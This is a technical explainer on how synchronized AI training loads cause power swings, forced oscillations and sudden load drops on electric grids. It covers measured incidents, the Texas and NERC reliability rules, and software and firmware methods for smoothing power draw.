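Small pushes can build up a large motion in a pendulum if they match its natural rhythm, an effect called resonance. A power grid also has natural rhythms, called modes, because its generators are heavy spinning machines that pull on each other through the transmission lines. A disturbance makes the generators swing slightly, and the motion normally dies away. In a forced oscillation, an outside source keeps pushing, and the grid oscillates at the source's frequency for as long as the pushing lasts.

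For a simple oscillator, the response to a steady push, compared with the response to a very slow one, is

1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Here r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, and ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the motion dies away. With a damping ratio of 0.05, the response is multiplied by 10 at the natural frequency, 1.3 at half that frequency, and 0.33 at twice that frequency. Raising the damping ratio to 0.15 lowers the peak factor to 3.3. A real grid has many modes, but the response of each still depends mostly on how closely the frequencies match and how well the grid damps that mode.

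Choukse and colleagues give the frequencies at which different parts of the power system respond:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Generators in one region against those in another, across long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant, or in plants close together |
| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a single turbine-generator shaft, twisting against each other |

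They also analyzed power readings from a large production run on NVIDIA H100s and found the oscillations concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That band covers the first two rows but ends well below the third. The paper describes the band as close to the resonant frequencies of turbine shafts, but its own figures don't support this.

Power swings from training could still reach the shaft range in other ways. Harmonics extend that far, although in the example run no component above 7 Hz exceeds about 3 MW. Less abrupt changes in power would make the harmonics smaller still. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), notes that power also varies within the computing phase and that these faster fluctuations may fall between 5 and 59 Hz.

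A match with a regional mode is more plausible. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, lists the dominant modes of the three main US grids in *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019). The last column gives the step length that would match each mode.

| Grid | Dominant modes | Matching step length |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.16–0.33 Hz | 3–6.3 seconds |
| Western | 0.24–0.42 Hz | 2.4–4.2 seconds |
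| Texas | 0.6–0.75 Hz | 1.3–1.7 seconds |

The example run's 0.5 Hz rhythm and its harmonics miss all of these ranges. But the step length changes with the model, the batch size, the number of chips and any power cap. If a cap slowed the example run by 25 percent during a curtailment, each step would take 2.7 seconds and the rhythm would fall to about 0.37 Hz, inside the Western range. The second harmonic would be at 0.75 Hz, at the edge of the Texas range. The cap would also make the swing smaller, but an operator planning a deep cap should still check where it moves the frequency.

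### The Florida oscillation of 2019

The best-documented example of how far a forced oscillation can spread began at a power plant in Florida. On January 11, 2019, a voltage connection failed there, and the false reading caused a steam turbine's controls to close and reopen its valves about every four seconds (0.25 Hz). The turbine's output swung by around 200 MW.

The oscillation matched a natural mode of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that serves most of eastern North America. Power flows swung by about 50 MW as far away as New England. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes, until the plant's staff shut the turbine down. Grid operators elsewhere didn't confirm the source until several hours later, and some had considered taking large generators offline for safety.

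NERC gives three conditions for a strong resonance: the source's frequency must match the mode's, the source must be in a part of the grid that participates strongly in the mode, and the mode must be poorly damped. The Florida event met the first two, but the mode was well damped. A similar disturbance could have had a larger effect on a poorly damped mode.

A training run with the same proportions as the example would swing by 200 MW if it drew about 460 MW, and developers are already planning campuses larger than that. But the run could repeat the Florida event only if it also had the right step length and location, and if its developer did nothing to smooth the power.

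### Flicker

Power swings can also cause flicker, a visible, repeated change in the brightness of lights. When a large load draws more current, the voltage nearby sags slightly, and it recovers when the load falls. Flicker doesn't need resonance and is mainly a local problem.

The voltage change depends on the strength of the grid at that point, expressed as short-circuit capacity. Dividing the power swing by this capacity gives a rough upper limit on the change. A 44 MW swing would change the voltage by at most about 0.9 percent where the capacity is 5,000 megavolt-amperes, but by up to 4.4 percent where it is 1,000. A remote site at the end of a long line is therefore more likely to disturb its neighbors' voltage than one beside a major substation.

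*Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), from the grid engineering group ESIG, lists flicker as a separate risk from oscillations and generator damage. Flicker is probably the least serious of the three for the grid as a whole. *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* says a NERC task force rated harmonics and voltage fluctuations from large loads as a low-priority risk to the bulk power system.

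### What utilities have measured

The swings in power demand during training are well established. Choukse and colleagues' paper includes production readings, and Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce the load profile of a real AI data center and mention that the utility American Electric Power has reported similar profiles. There is much less evidence of how these swings affect the grid.

The most detailed study comes from Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data-center region. In July 2025, after one transmission line went out of service, its operators saw power on another line swing by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100 MW data center, although the timing had suggested that the outage made the grid unstable. The data center's load had been cycling at 0.4 Hz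 before the outage, which only forced the whole swing onto a single line.

Mishra and colleagues then checked the nearest power plant, which has four gas turbines and a capacity of 700 MW. The plant showed no response to the swings because they had spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, so only a small fraction reached any one part of the grid.

The frequency of the data center's power swings also changed over the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and most often 0.2 Hz after that, with 0.4 Hz appearing only nearly a year after the site opened. If each cycle was a training step, the steps lasted about 1.4, 5 and 2.5 seconds. One would expect such changes at a site that trains one model after another, but Mishra and colleagues don't identify the workload. The swings were only 10 to 15 percent of the site's rated power, well below the 44 percent in the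 example run. Shannon Miller, whose company works on power systems for data centers, told Malik that half of a 1-gigawatt site's load can come and go every few seconds. If the workload was training, the Dominion measurements suggest that swings that large aren't typical, although they cover only one site.

Utilities have also recorded faster oscillations at data centers, but training did not cause them. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) lists two cases seen by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The first, in July 2024, was about 40 MW. The second, in October 2024, was about 50 MW from peak to peak at around 23 Hz, well within the range of turbine shafts' natural frequencies. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the October load was a cryptocurrency mine. They attribute oscillations at non-AI data centers to the electronics that convert the power, not to the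 rhythm of the computing.

### Can existing sensors see the swings?

The October event also exposed a problem with the sensors. Grid operators mostly rely on phasor measurement units, which summarize the voltage and current waves and typically report 30 to 120 times a second. The unit at the cryptocurrency mine reported an oscillation of 25 MW at 7.5 Hz. A recorder at the same place, which captured the waves themselves, showed that the oscillation was twice as large and about three times as fast.

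The frequency was wrong because a sensor that reports 30 times a second can't correctly measure oscillations faster than 15 Hz, so one at 22.5 Hz appears to be at 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 Hz. The size was wrong because the sensor filters out signals far from the grid's normal 60 Hz. Reporting more often corrects the frequency but not necessarily the size. The industry standard guarantees accuracy only for oscillations up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the class of sensor, as Chatterjee (2026) notes in slides with the same title as the PNNL report.

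These sensors are therefore good enough for measuring the basic rhythm of a training run and the oscillations it might cause between regions, but they could badly understate oscillations in the shaft range. So the lack of utility reports of training runs shaking turbine shafts is weaker evidence than it seems. Recorders that capture the full waves would show whether this happens, but they produce so much data that utilities usually save it only when a disturbance triggers them. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend using both kinds of instrument, for instance by analyzing the waves at the substation and sending only a summary to the control room.

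### What is only modelled

Nobody has yet reported a training run causing a region-wide oscillation. The evidence that one could comes from simulations. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) added seven 1-gigawatt data centers to a standard model of the western US grid, where they made up 11.5 percent of the load. A fifth of each site's capacity fluctuated at between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, with power falling by an average of 30 percent during each exchange.

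The grid's alternating current normally runs at 60 Hz. In the simulation, that frequency oscillated by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. When Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia, which resists changes in their speed, the oscillation exceeded 0.4 Hz. Three large sites disturbed the grid more than seven smaller ones with the same total load.

The size of the oscillation depends heavily on whether the frequency of the data centers' power swings matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, which gave the grid the lowest inertia of all their cases. The oscillation was still smaller than in the original case, because the change had removed a mode near 1 Hz that the data centers had been exciting.

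However, the model grid already had unstable modes at 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz before any load began to fluctuate. An unstable mode grows after even a slight disturbance, and no operator would knowingly run a grid in that condition. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing cases such as large and small sites, but it probably exaggerates how strongly a healthy grid would respond. Better models are hard to build because utilities know little about the loads. Malik reports that NERC examined more than 33 gigawatts of operating US data centers and found that about three-quarters of the load models did not adequately represent the data centers' dynamic behavior.

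### Has AI training damaged anything?

The reported damage is to equipment at data centers, not to the public grid. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for Bloomberg. Several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines that supplied data centers. One unnamed person said that gas turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which trains large models. The head of GeoPura, a company that supplies hydrogen for smoothing power, said turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK. Some batteries installed to absorb the swings needed replacing within months or even weeks.

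These accounts are plausible because a site that generates its own power has little besides its own generators to absorb the swing. If the example run relied on its own turbines, they would absorb the full 44 MW swing on every step, 1,800 times an hour. On a large grid, hundreds of generators share the swing, as the Dominion study illustrates. Repeated load changes can also wear out a machine even without resonance.

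But the accounts don't include an engineering investigation that links a particular failure to training steps. Turbines also crack for other reasons, and some of the people interviewed sell products that smooth power. The same caution applies to Investor's Business Daily's *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*. It quotes a Penn State researcher who has only heard from others about generator shafts snapping, including one on a machine of at least 50 MW. Tesla, which sells large batteries, helped pay for his team's research.

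The case is weaker still for the public grid, where no public investigation has traced damage to an AI training run. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing loads, but they cite a 2019 NERC document, the same one they cite for the Florida oscillation. A faulty power plant caused that oscillation.

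## Sudden load drops and limits on ramping

The power swings within each training step last about a second, and then the load comes back. When a run stops, its load drops in the same way but stays down, so the grid has to adjust to a lower level of demand.

A ramp is a change in a site's total power draw, and the ramp rate is the speed of that change. In a trip, protective equipment disconnects the load, for example because the voltage has dropped too low.

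A trip and a halt in training can happen separately. If a site's protection system disconnects it from the grid while batteries and backup generators keep the servers running, the grid loses 100 MW of load but the example run continues. If a chip fails, the run stops and most of the load disappears, even though nothing has tripped.

### What happens when a run stops

Pausing the example run in place cuts its draw from 100 MW to between 34 and 42 MW. The GPUs account for about 43 MW of the reduction, and their power falls within a fraction of a second. The draw from cooling and other equipment falls more slowly.

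A crash has nearly the same effect but comes without warning. The other 54,999 GPUs may draw more power while waiting for a failed chip than they would if paused, but that load also disappears once the software times out and the processes exit. At the failure rate assumed for the example run, this happens about once per hour of training. When training resumes, all the GPUs start together, so the load returns just as suddenly.

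The terms of the Phoenix trial would allow the example run to ramp at about 1.7 MW per minute. Even if a crash took a full minute to remove 60 MW, the load would fall at about 35 times that rate.

Losing load raises the grid's frequency because the generators' turbines still receive the same steam or gas. The surplus energy makes them spin faster. At first, the frequency rises at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

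where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load and S is the combined capacity of the generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output.

Suppose the example run relied on its own turbines, with a combined capacity of 150 MW and an H of 4 seconds. Losing 60 MW of load would raise the frequency by 3 Hz per second. Automatic controls called governors would start closing the turbines' valves, but that can take several seconds, and the turbines might shut themselves down first.

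On a large grid, the frequency rises far less, and governors stop the rise within seconds. Grid operators then order power plants to reduce output, which takes minutes because large boilers and turbines can't safely change temperature quickly.

A sudden load drop also raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines lower the voltage, so utilities connect capacitor banks to support it. When the load disappears, the capacitors are still connected and push the voltage too high.

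### The load losses in Northern Virginia

The largest sudden losses of data center load have occurred in Northern Virginia, in the utility Dominion Energy's territory. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of load disappeared after faults, or short circuits, on a transmission line. The loss was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

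According to POWER Magazine's summary of NERC's review of the event, protective equipment correctly cleared each of the six faults within 66 milliseconds. But the voltage nearby briefly fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and data centers' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them from the grid and switched them to backup power. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took four minutes to settle.

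About 1,260 MW of this load dropped off the grid only at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. ESIG (2026) describes facilities that count disturbances and switch to backup power after a set number, which would explain the pattern. A similar event on February 17, 2025, also removed about 1,500 MW.

The largest event so far happened on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from Dominion and PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region. A loosely bolted connection had overheated, and a conductor pulled free from a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment again cleared the fault properly, but the line automatically reconnected while the fault was still there, so the voltage dipped several times.

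Data centers with a combined load of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid about a minute later. PJM and Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW, less than the two drops combined, perhaps because some load had already returned. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first drop alone.

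Dominion's load fell by 22 percent, and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centers returned within half an hour.

PJM reports no significant harm to the grid's reliability, but the chair of its operating committee said the data centers should have stayed connected and that their settings are too sensitive. NERC has reviewed the 2024 event and a similar one in Texas, but does not appear to have published a review of the 2026 event.

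Nothing suggests that an AI training run caused any of these losses. The data centers were of all kinds, and Dominion describes the area as handling 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. They disconnected from the grid at the same time because they were all exposed to the same voltage dips.

A single run the size of the example would barely affect the frequency of a grid this large. If 3,800 MW raised it by 0.092 Hz, 60 MW would raise it by about 0.0015 Hz. The effect on local voltage could be more noticeable. Much larger runs would affect the whole grid. If one run with the example's proportions filled OpenAI's planned 3,200 MW campus in Georgia, one failed chip could remove about 2,000 MW of load, more than the grid lost in July 2024.

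Training sites are also just as exposed to voltage dips as other data centers. CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international power engineering association, lists two data centers, of 68 and 80 MW, that tripped after faults on American Electric Power's grid.

### Limits on ramps and short-term variation

A ramp limit caps how fast a site's average power can change, usually in megawatts per minute. It doesn't restrict the power swings within each training step, because the average over a minute hardly changes while a run repeats the same step. To restrict these swings, a grid operator needs a separate limit on the difference between the highest and lowest draw within a short period.

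Suppose the example site is allowed to change its average power by up to 5 MW per minute and to vary its power by up to 10 MW within any period of a few seconds. Its 44 MW swing in normal training meets the first limit but exceeds the second, and a crash exceeds both.

These numbers are illustrative, because the United States has no common standard for ramps. *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), a proposal from California's grid operator, CAISO, includes ramp-rate limits. Recent rules elsewhere are mainly meant to prevent a repeat of the Virginia events.

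### Ride-through in Texas

Ride-through is a site's ability to stay connected during a disturbance on the grid. Texas has adopted a detailed rule on it, called NOGRR282, which took effect on August 1, 2026. The text, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), sets how long a large computational load has to stay connected at each voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
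|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for about five minutes when it is somewhat outside that range. Customers are exempt if the service they provide to the grid requires them to disconnect, as in the Fast Frequency Response program.

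A site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier load within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 90 percent. If it switches to another power source during the dip, it has only half a second. The grid operator ERCOT explains in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that without these limits, several nearby sites could drop more load at once than the grid can safely lose.

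Henry writes that power must not rise too quickly during the return to normal load. NOGRR282 does little to ensure this, because it sets a deadline for the return but no limit in megawatts per minute.

The rule would have covered the dips of July 2024, which were all shorter than 0.15 seconds. It also prohibits sites from disconnecting just because they have counted a certain number of dips. If a site's equipment has to use a counter, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The rule might not have prevented the second wave in 2026, because until 2028 sites may still disconnect if the voltage stays above 108 percent for five seconds.

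Many existing sites are exempt, including those already operating on November 14, 2025. Data center companies asked for a later cutoff, and some industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such requirements on them. A site that breaks the rule must investigate and correct the problem, and ERCOT can disconnect the site if it poses an imminent risk.

A synchronous run makes this rule harder to meet. If a voltage dip crashes one of the example run's 6,875 servers, the site's load falls by about 60 percent, and restarting the run cannot restore it within two seconds. The backup power in every rack therefore has to work, unless other equipment can maintain the site's power draw during the restart.

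The power swings also complicate compliance. The example site draws between 56 and 100 MW within a normal step. If a fault occurs at the peak and ERCOT measures the recovery during a gradient exchange, the site could appear noncompliant even though the run never stopped. NOGRR282 doesn't specify which point in the cycle counts as the load before the fault.

If a chip fails while the grid is healthy, the rule doesn't apply. A run could drop 60 MW every hour and still comply, unless its connection agreement or another rule limits its ramps.

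### NERC's alert and the national standards

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about computational loads. It had already found, after a lower-level alert, that grid companies generally lacked adequate methods for handling them. In NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), it asks the companies that plan, own and operate the grid to take seven actions:

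1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its fastest expected ramps up and down, its backup power settings, and whether it trains AI models.
2. Study how much computational load an area can take, and what would happen if much of it left at once.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
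4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible at full load and at no load.
5. Make sure that ordinary, properly cleared faults don't cause sites to lose power, and work with customers to improve ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up ways to communicate with sites and give them instructions.

The grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but they don't have to take the seven actions. The alert states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation" and that NERC won't penalize companies that fail to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) instead describes the seven as actions that companies "must implement," but the alert's wording is more reliable because it sets out what NERC's rules require. Data centers did not have to respond because NERC didn't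 yet regulate them.

NERC is developing binding standards for computational loads. On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit the first ones by December 31, 2026. FERC (2026) also asked for a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new draft standards, which cover connecting and modeling sites, exchanging operating data, and coordinating protective equipment.

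The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The example run would be large enough. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, so NERC appears to have met the deadline with about a month to spare. The standards still need FERC's approval.

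This first set doesn't include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. NERC's working group on large loads has suggested using the Texas rule as a baseline. In September, PJM (2026) presented its own plan for requirements on ride-through and load recovery after a fault.

### Stopping the example run over 15 minutes

An operator with advance notice can reduce the load gradually instead of stopping the run suddenly. Suppose the example run has 55 replicas of 1,000 GPUs each, and the site has to meet the illustrative limits of 5 MW per minute and 10 MW of short-term variation. Suppose also that other equipment already smooths the ordinary power swings. The run will draw about 38 MW once it is paused in place, the middle of the estimated range, so it has to shed 62 MW.

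The operator first lowers the power cap on every GPU from 1,000 to 700 watts. This cuts GPU power by 16.5 MW and, if a third of the other equipment's power falls in proportion, saves another 4.5 MW. The operator then pauses the replicas in 11 groups of five. Pausing each group reduces the site's power by about 3.7 MW.

| Time | Action | Site power | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0–5 | Lower every cap by 60 watts per minute | 100 → 79 MW | 100% → about 78% |
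| Minutes 5–15 | Pause five replicas every 55 seconds | 79 → 38 MW | 78% → 0 |
| Hold | Keep all replicas paused | 38 MW | 0 |
| First 10 minutes of return | Restart five replicas every 55 seconds, still capped | 38 → 79 MW | 0 → 78% |
| Last 5 minutes of return | Raise every cap by 60 watts per minute | 79 → 100 MW | 78% → 100% |

The site's power changes by just over 4 MW per minute throughout. Lowering the caps first makes the later steps smaller, since stopping five replicas at full power would cut the load by 5.6 MW at once.

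The last group to pause has the newest version of the model, so it should save a checkpoint before it stops and be the first to restart. The other groups then copy the current model from it as they rejoin. If the run keeps the same batch size, each step takes more than 20 seconds with five replicas running, so the first groups to return have plenty of time to copy the model. Later groups have less time because steps get shorter as replicas return.

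Each ramp loses a little over six minutes of training compared with running at full speed until the deadline and then stopping abruptly. The two ramps together lose about 12,000 GPU-hours, which is 7 percent of the 165,000 lost in a three-hour hold but more than the 9,200 lost in a ten-minute one.

If the site has to shed nearly all its load, as the Texas order for the 260 MW data center requires, the operator can keep reducing it by shutting down a few racks at a time. At the same rate, going from 38 MW to about 12 MW takes another six minutes. That brings the total to 21 minutes, within the order's 30-minute limit.

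The weak point of this plan is resizing, because the remaining replicas may stall for a few seconds while they reorganize each time a group leaves or returns. A stall halfway through the second stage would cut the site's load from about 58 MW to 38 MW before it recovered, a drop of twice the permitted variation. An operator would need to measure these stalls before relying on the plan.

If the software can't remove replicas, the operator can still lower the power caps before stopping the run. With every GPU capped at 500 watts, the site draws about 65 MW, and stopping then cuts the load by 27 MW at once instead of 62 MW. That drop would still exceed the 10 MW limit.

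A crash leaves no time for any of this. Even software that can continue training without a failed replica doesn't prevent the drop, because the healthy replicas stall before they resume. In Meta's largest test, they stalled for about three minutes. The site therefore needs chips whose firmware lowers power gradually, or batteries that charge as the load disappears. Spreading a 60 MW drop over 15 minutes means using or storing about 7.5 MWh that the run no longer needs, although a faster restart would reduce that amount.

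## Smoothing power with software and chip firmware

Site operators can keep a run's power from dipping by giving its GPUs filler work while they exchange gradients. The GPUs usually multiply meaningless matrices, and they discard the results. Power demand stays nearly level, but the operator pays for electricity that doesn't contribute to training.

### What it costs to fill the dips

The minimum draw that a chip has to keep up, even when it has no useful work, is its power floor. If the dips take up a fraction d of each step, and the floor shrinks the swing by R megawatts, the filler raises the site's average draw by

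E = d × R

In the example run, each GPU draws 1,000 watts for 1.6 seconds and then 209 watts for 0.4 seconds, so d is 0.2. Without smoothing, the site averages about 91 MW.

| Power floor per GPU | Remaining swing | Extra average draw | Increase in the site's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 MW | – | – |
| 500 W | 28 MW | 3.2 MW | 3.5% |
| 650 W | 19 MW | 4.9 MW | 5.3% |
| 800 W | 11 MW | 6.5 MW | 7.1% |
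| 900 W | 5.5 MW | 7.6 MW | 8.3% |

Each megawatt of swing removed raises average power use by 0.2 MW, however high the floor already is. If engineers overlap more communication with computing, so that the dip lasts 0.2 seconds of a 1.8-second step, the increase falls to 0.11 MW. A higher floor also shrinks the slow component of the swing and its harmonics by the same proportion. With a 900-watt floor, the 33 MW component at 0.5 Hz falls to about 4 MW.

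The extra power that a floor uses grows with the size of the run. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives typical figures for 100,000 H100s, which each draw 700 watts while computing and about 100 when idle. They compute for 80 percent of each step, and grid demand swings by 66.7 MW. A floor of 630 watts per GPU would remove about 59 MW of that swing and use an extra 12 MW around the clock.

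Storing energy avoids most of this waste. In a test with two old GPUs, Jensen and colleagues' battery prototype used 19 percent less energy than software that filled the dips in power.

Electricity may still cost less than the lost training time. At an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour, a 900-watt floor costs the example run about $530 an hour. If the filler also slows training by 3 percent, the run loses 1,650 GPU-hours every hour, worth about $5,000 at $3 each. A method that wastes more energy but slows training less can therefore cost less overall.

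### Software that detects idle GPUs

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs beside the training job on each GPU and reads counters that measure the chip's activity. When activity falls below a preset level, Firefly starts running matrix multiplications, and it stops them when the training job needs the GPU again. It can raise a GPU's power draw to its thermal design power (TDP).

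The training software often begins an all-reduce while the GPU is still computing at nearly full power, so the start of an all-reduce is a poor signal for starting the filler. Choukse and colleagues also considered using a low-priority job as filler, so that the energy would go to useful work. The GPU would then have to save and restore that job's state around each dip, which would delay the smoothing and slow the main run.

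The filler has to start quickly. NVIDIA's GPUs can report their activity within 1 to 100 milliseconds, but only the slower counters are reliable. If the filler in the example run started 100 milliseconds late and then filled the rest of the dip completely, the 0.5 Hz component would still be about 9 MW. With a 5-millisecond delay, it would be about 0.4 MW.

Stopping the filler is harder because the counters don't separate one program's activity from another's. While the filler runs, the GPU looks busy whether or not training has resumed, so Firefly has to pause its own work periodically to check. Choukse and colleagues got the resulting slowdown below 5 percent, but processing the readings every millisecond used a considerable number of processor cores and much of the bandwidth between GPU and host.

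Firefly also makes crashes more likely. It shares each GPU with the training job through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which puts both programs in one working environment, so a fault in the filler can crash the training job. If each copy of Firefly did this once in 100 years, the example run would still have an extra failure about every 16 hours. Cloud providers would also need their customers' help to install and tune the software, because customers usually control the rented GPUs directly.

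Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a way to avoid the periodic pauses. The software keeps sending the GPU a tiny task and measures how long it takes to come back. On an idle GPU the task returns at once, and on a busy one it waits in line. The program then follows three rules:

1. If the task returns quickly, add filler.
2. If the time is in a middle range, change nothing.
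3. If the task takes too long, the filler is competing with training, so stop it immediately.

In Oracle's example, the software averages 100 of these measurements to get one sample, and waits at most 25 microseconds for each measurement. A sample therefore takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, and the software reacts within about two samples, or 5 milliseconds.

This method requires a separate high-priority processor thread for each GPU, and engineers have to calibrate the time limits for each type of machine. It measures how busy a GPU is, not how many watts it draws, so Oracle checks the result against slower power readings.

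Oracle says it adopted this approach for its cloud because it could test the approach quickly on real training jobs with existing machines. But the power trace it published comes from a synthetic workload, and it describes the performance loss only as minimal.

### Meta's always-on smoother

Ardestani and colleagues considered two ways to trigger the filler at Meta and rejected both. Having the training software signal each dip would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. Using power readings would not have required these changes, but Meta's monitoring was too slow to start and stop the filler on time.

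Meta's smoother therefore runs all the time, sending instructions to the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. The instructions use only data in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, so the smoother takes up no GPU memory or cache. The exchange of gradients needs that memory for its own traffic.

The smoother times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset limit, the training job is probably using the same part of the chip, and the smoother stops using that part. It does this separately for each of the GPU's processing units, so it can keep idle units busy while others run the training job. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3 percent. A developer turns the feature on with a single setting.

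The smoother can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200. If the GPUs drew nothing else during the exchange, the example run would still swing by about 11 MW. But Ardestani and colleagues report that the smoother completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning a whole region. Ordinary communication work probably drew some of the remaining power.

This is the strongest published evidence that software can smooth the power draw of a very large run. It comes from Meta, which built the software but doesn't sell it.

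### Google's compiler

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes how Google changed the compiler for its TPUs to plan the smoothing before a program runs. The compiler looks for markers in the program that tend to accompany changes in power, such as the flags that make chips wait for each other. The system then balances the activity of the chip's main computing blocks around those points.

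In Google's test, power fluctuations shrank by nearly 50 percent, while training slowed by less than 1 percent and average power rose slightly. The temperature of the chip's hottest spot varied by about 10°C instead of 20°C. This should reduce wear, since repeated heating and cooling can warp parts and degrade the material that carries heat away.

The method suits Google because it designs both the chip and the compiler. Choukse and colleagues preferred live monitoring to a compiler for NVIDIA's GPUs because it's hard to tell from a call to the communication library when computation will end. Google's result is more modest than Meta's. Halving the example run's swing would leave 22 MW, more than twice the illustrative 10 MW limit on short-term variation.

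### The GB200's settings

NVIDIA built power smoothing into the GB200. Its *Power and Thermals* gives the reason, which is that large synchronized power swings cause failures at utilities, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies, but it cites no cases. Chip firmware can react faster than a separate program, and a cloud provider can configure it from outside the job without the customer's help.

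According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, the feature requires a Blackwell chip or newer, and only an administrator can change its settings. The table lists the four most important settings, and its last column shows values that would suit the example run if the grid operator allowed average power to change by 5 MW per minute.

| Setting | What it controls | Example run |
|---|---|---|
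| Ramp-up rate | How fast a GPU's power may rise, in watts per second | 1.5 W/s |
| Ramp-down rate | How fast its power may fall | 1.5 W/s |
| Power floor | The minimum draw, as a percentage of the maximum | 90%, or 900 W |
| Stop delay | How long an idle GPU stays at the floor before it ramps down | 30 seconds |

The ramp limits apply when the run starts, stops or crashes. They don't affect ordinary steps, because power can move freely between the floor and the maximum.

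If the example run crashes, its GPUs stop computing and drop to 900 watts each, stay there for 30 seconds, and then ramp down to 209 watts over 7.6 minutes. The site loses 38 MW of load gradually instead of in a fraction of a second, but the GPUs use about 2.7 MWh more than if they had gone idle at once. With one crash an hour, the extra energy would be about 3 percent of the site's total.

A quick restart loses less training time. If the run resumes after two minutes, the GPUs are still drawing about 764 watts and need only 90 seconds to climb back to 900. From 209 watts, the climb takes 7.6 minutes, during which the run trains below full speed.

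The stop delay needed to cover the dip from saving a checkpoint depends on the ramp-down rate. At 1.5 watts per second, the power draw of a GPU with no stop delay would fall by only 15 watts during a ten-second save. At 100 watts per second, it would fall all the way to 209 watts, so the delay would have to last longer than the save.

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature with a floor of 65 percent of TDP on real GB200s, using an artificial load that switched on and off. For a 90 percent floor, they simulated the power readings of a real training run and found that energy use rose by 10.5 percent. That figure is plausible given the example run, where the same floor increases the site's energy use by 8 percent and the GPUs' energy use by 16 percent.

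The circuitry also wears out. NVIDIA's manual lists a reading for the percentage of the circuitry's lifetime remaining. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, call the expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say it depends on how often the feature runs and how much extra energy it uses. Oracle puts the lifetime at one to two years and doesn't consider the feature a practical long-term solution.

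Oracle has an interest in promoting its own software, and neither source states how much use its estimate assumes. The example run would be a hard case because it would have almost 16 million dips a year. Its operator should check how fast the remaining lifetime falls in the first few weeks before relying on the feature for a months-long run.

### Why it can miss a 10 MW limit

Operators can set the GB200's power floor no higher than 90 percent of TDP, and they can't lower the 110 percent limit on its brief peaks. A GPU's power can therefore still vary by 20 percent of TDP. Choukse and colleagues conclude that if a job's GPUs draw 100 MW and the utility allows only 10 MW of short-term variation, the feature can't meet the utility's limit, because the power could still vary by 20 MW.

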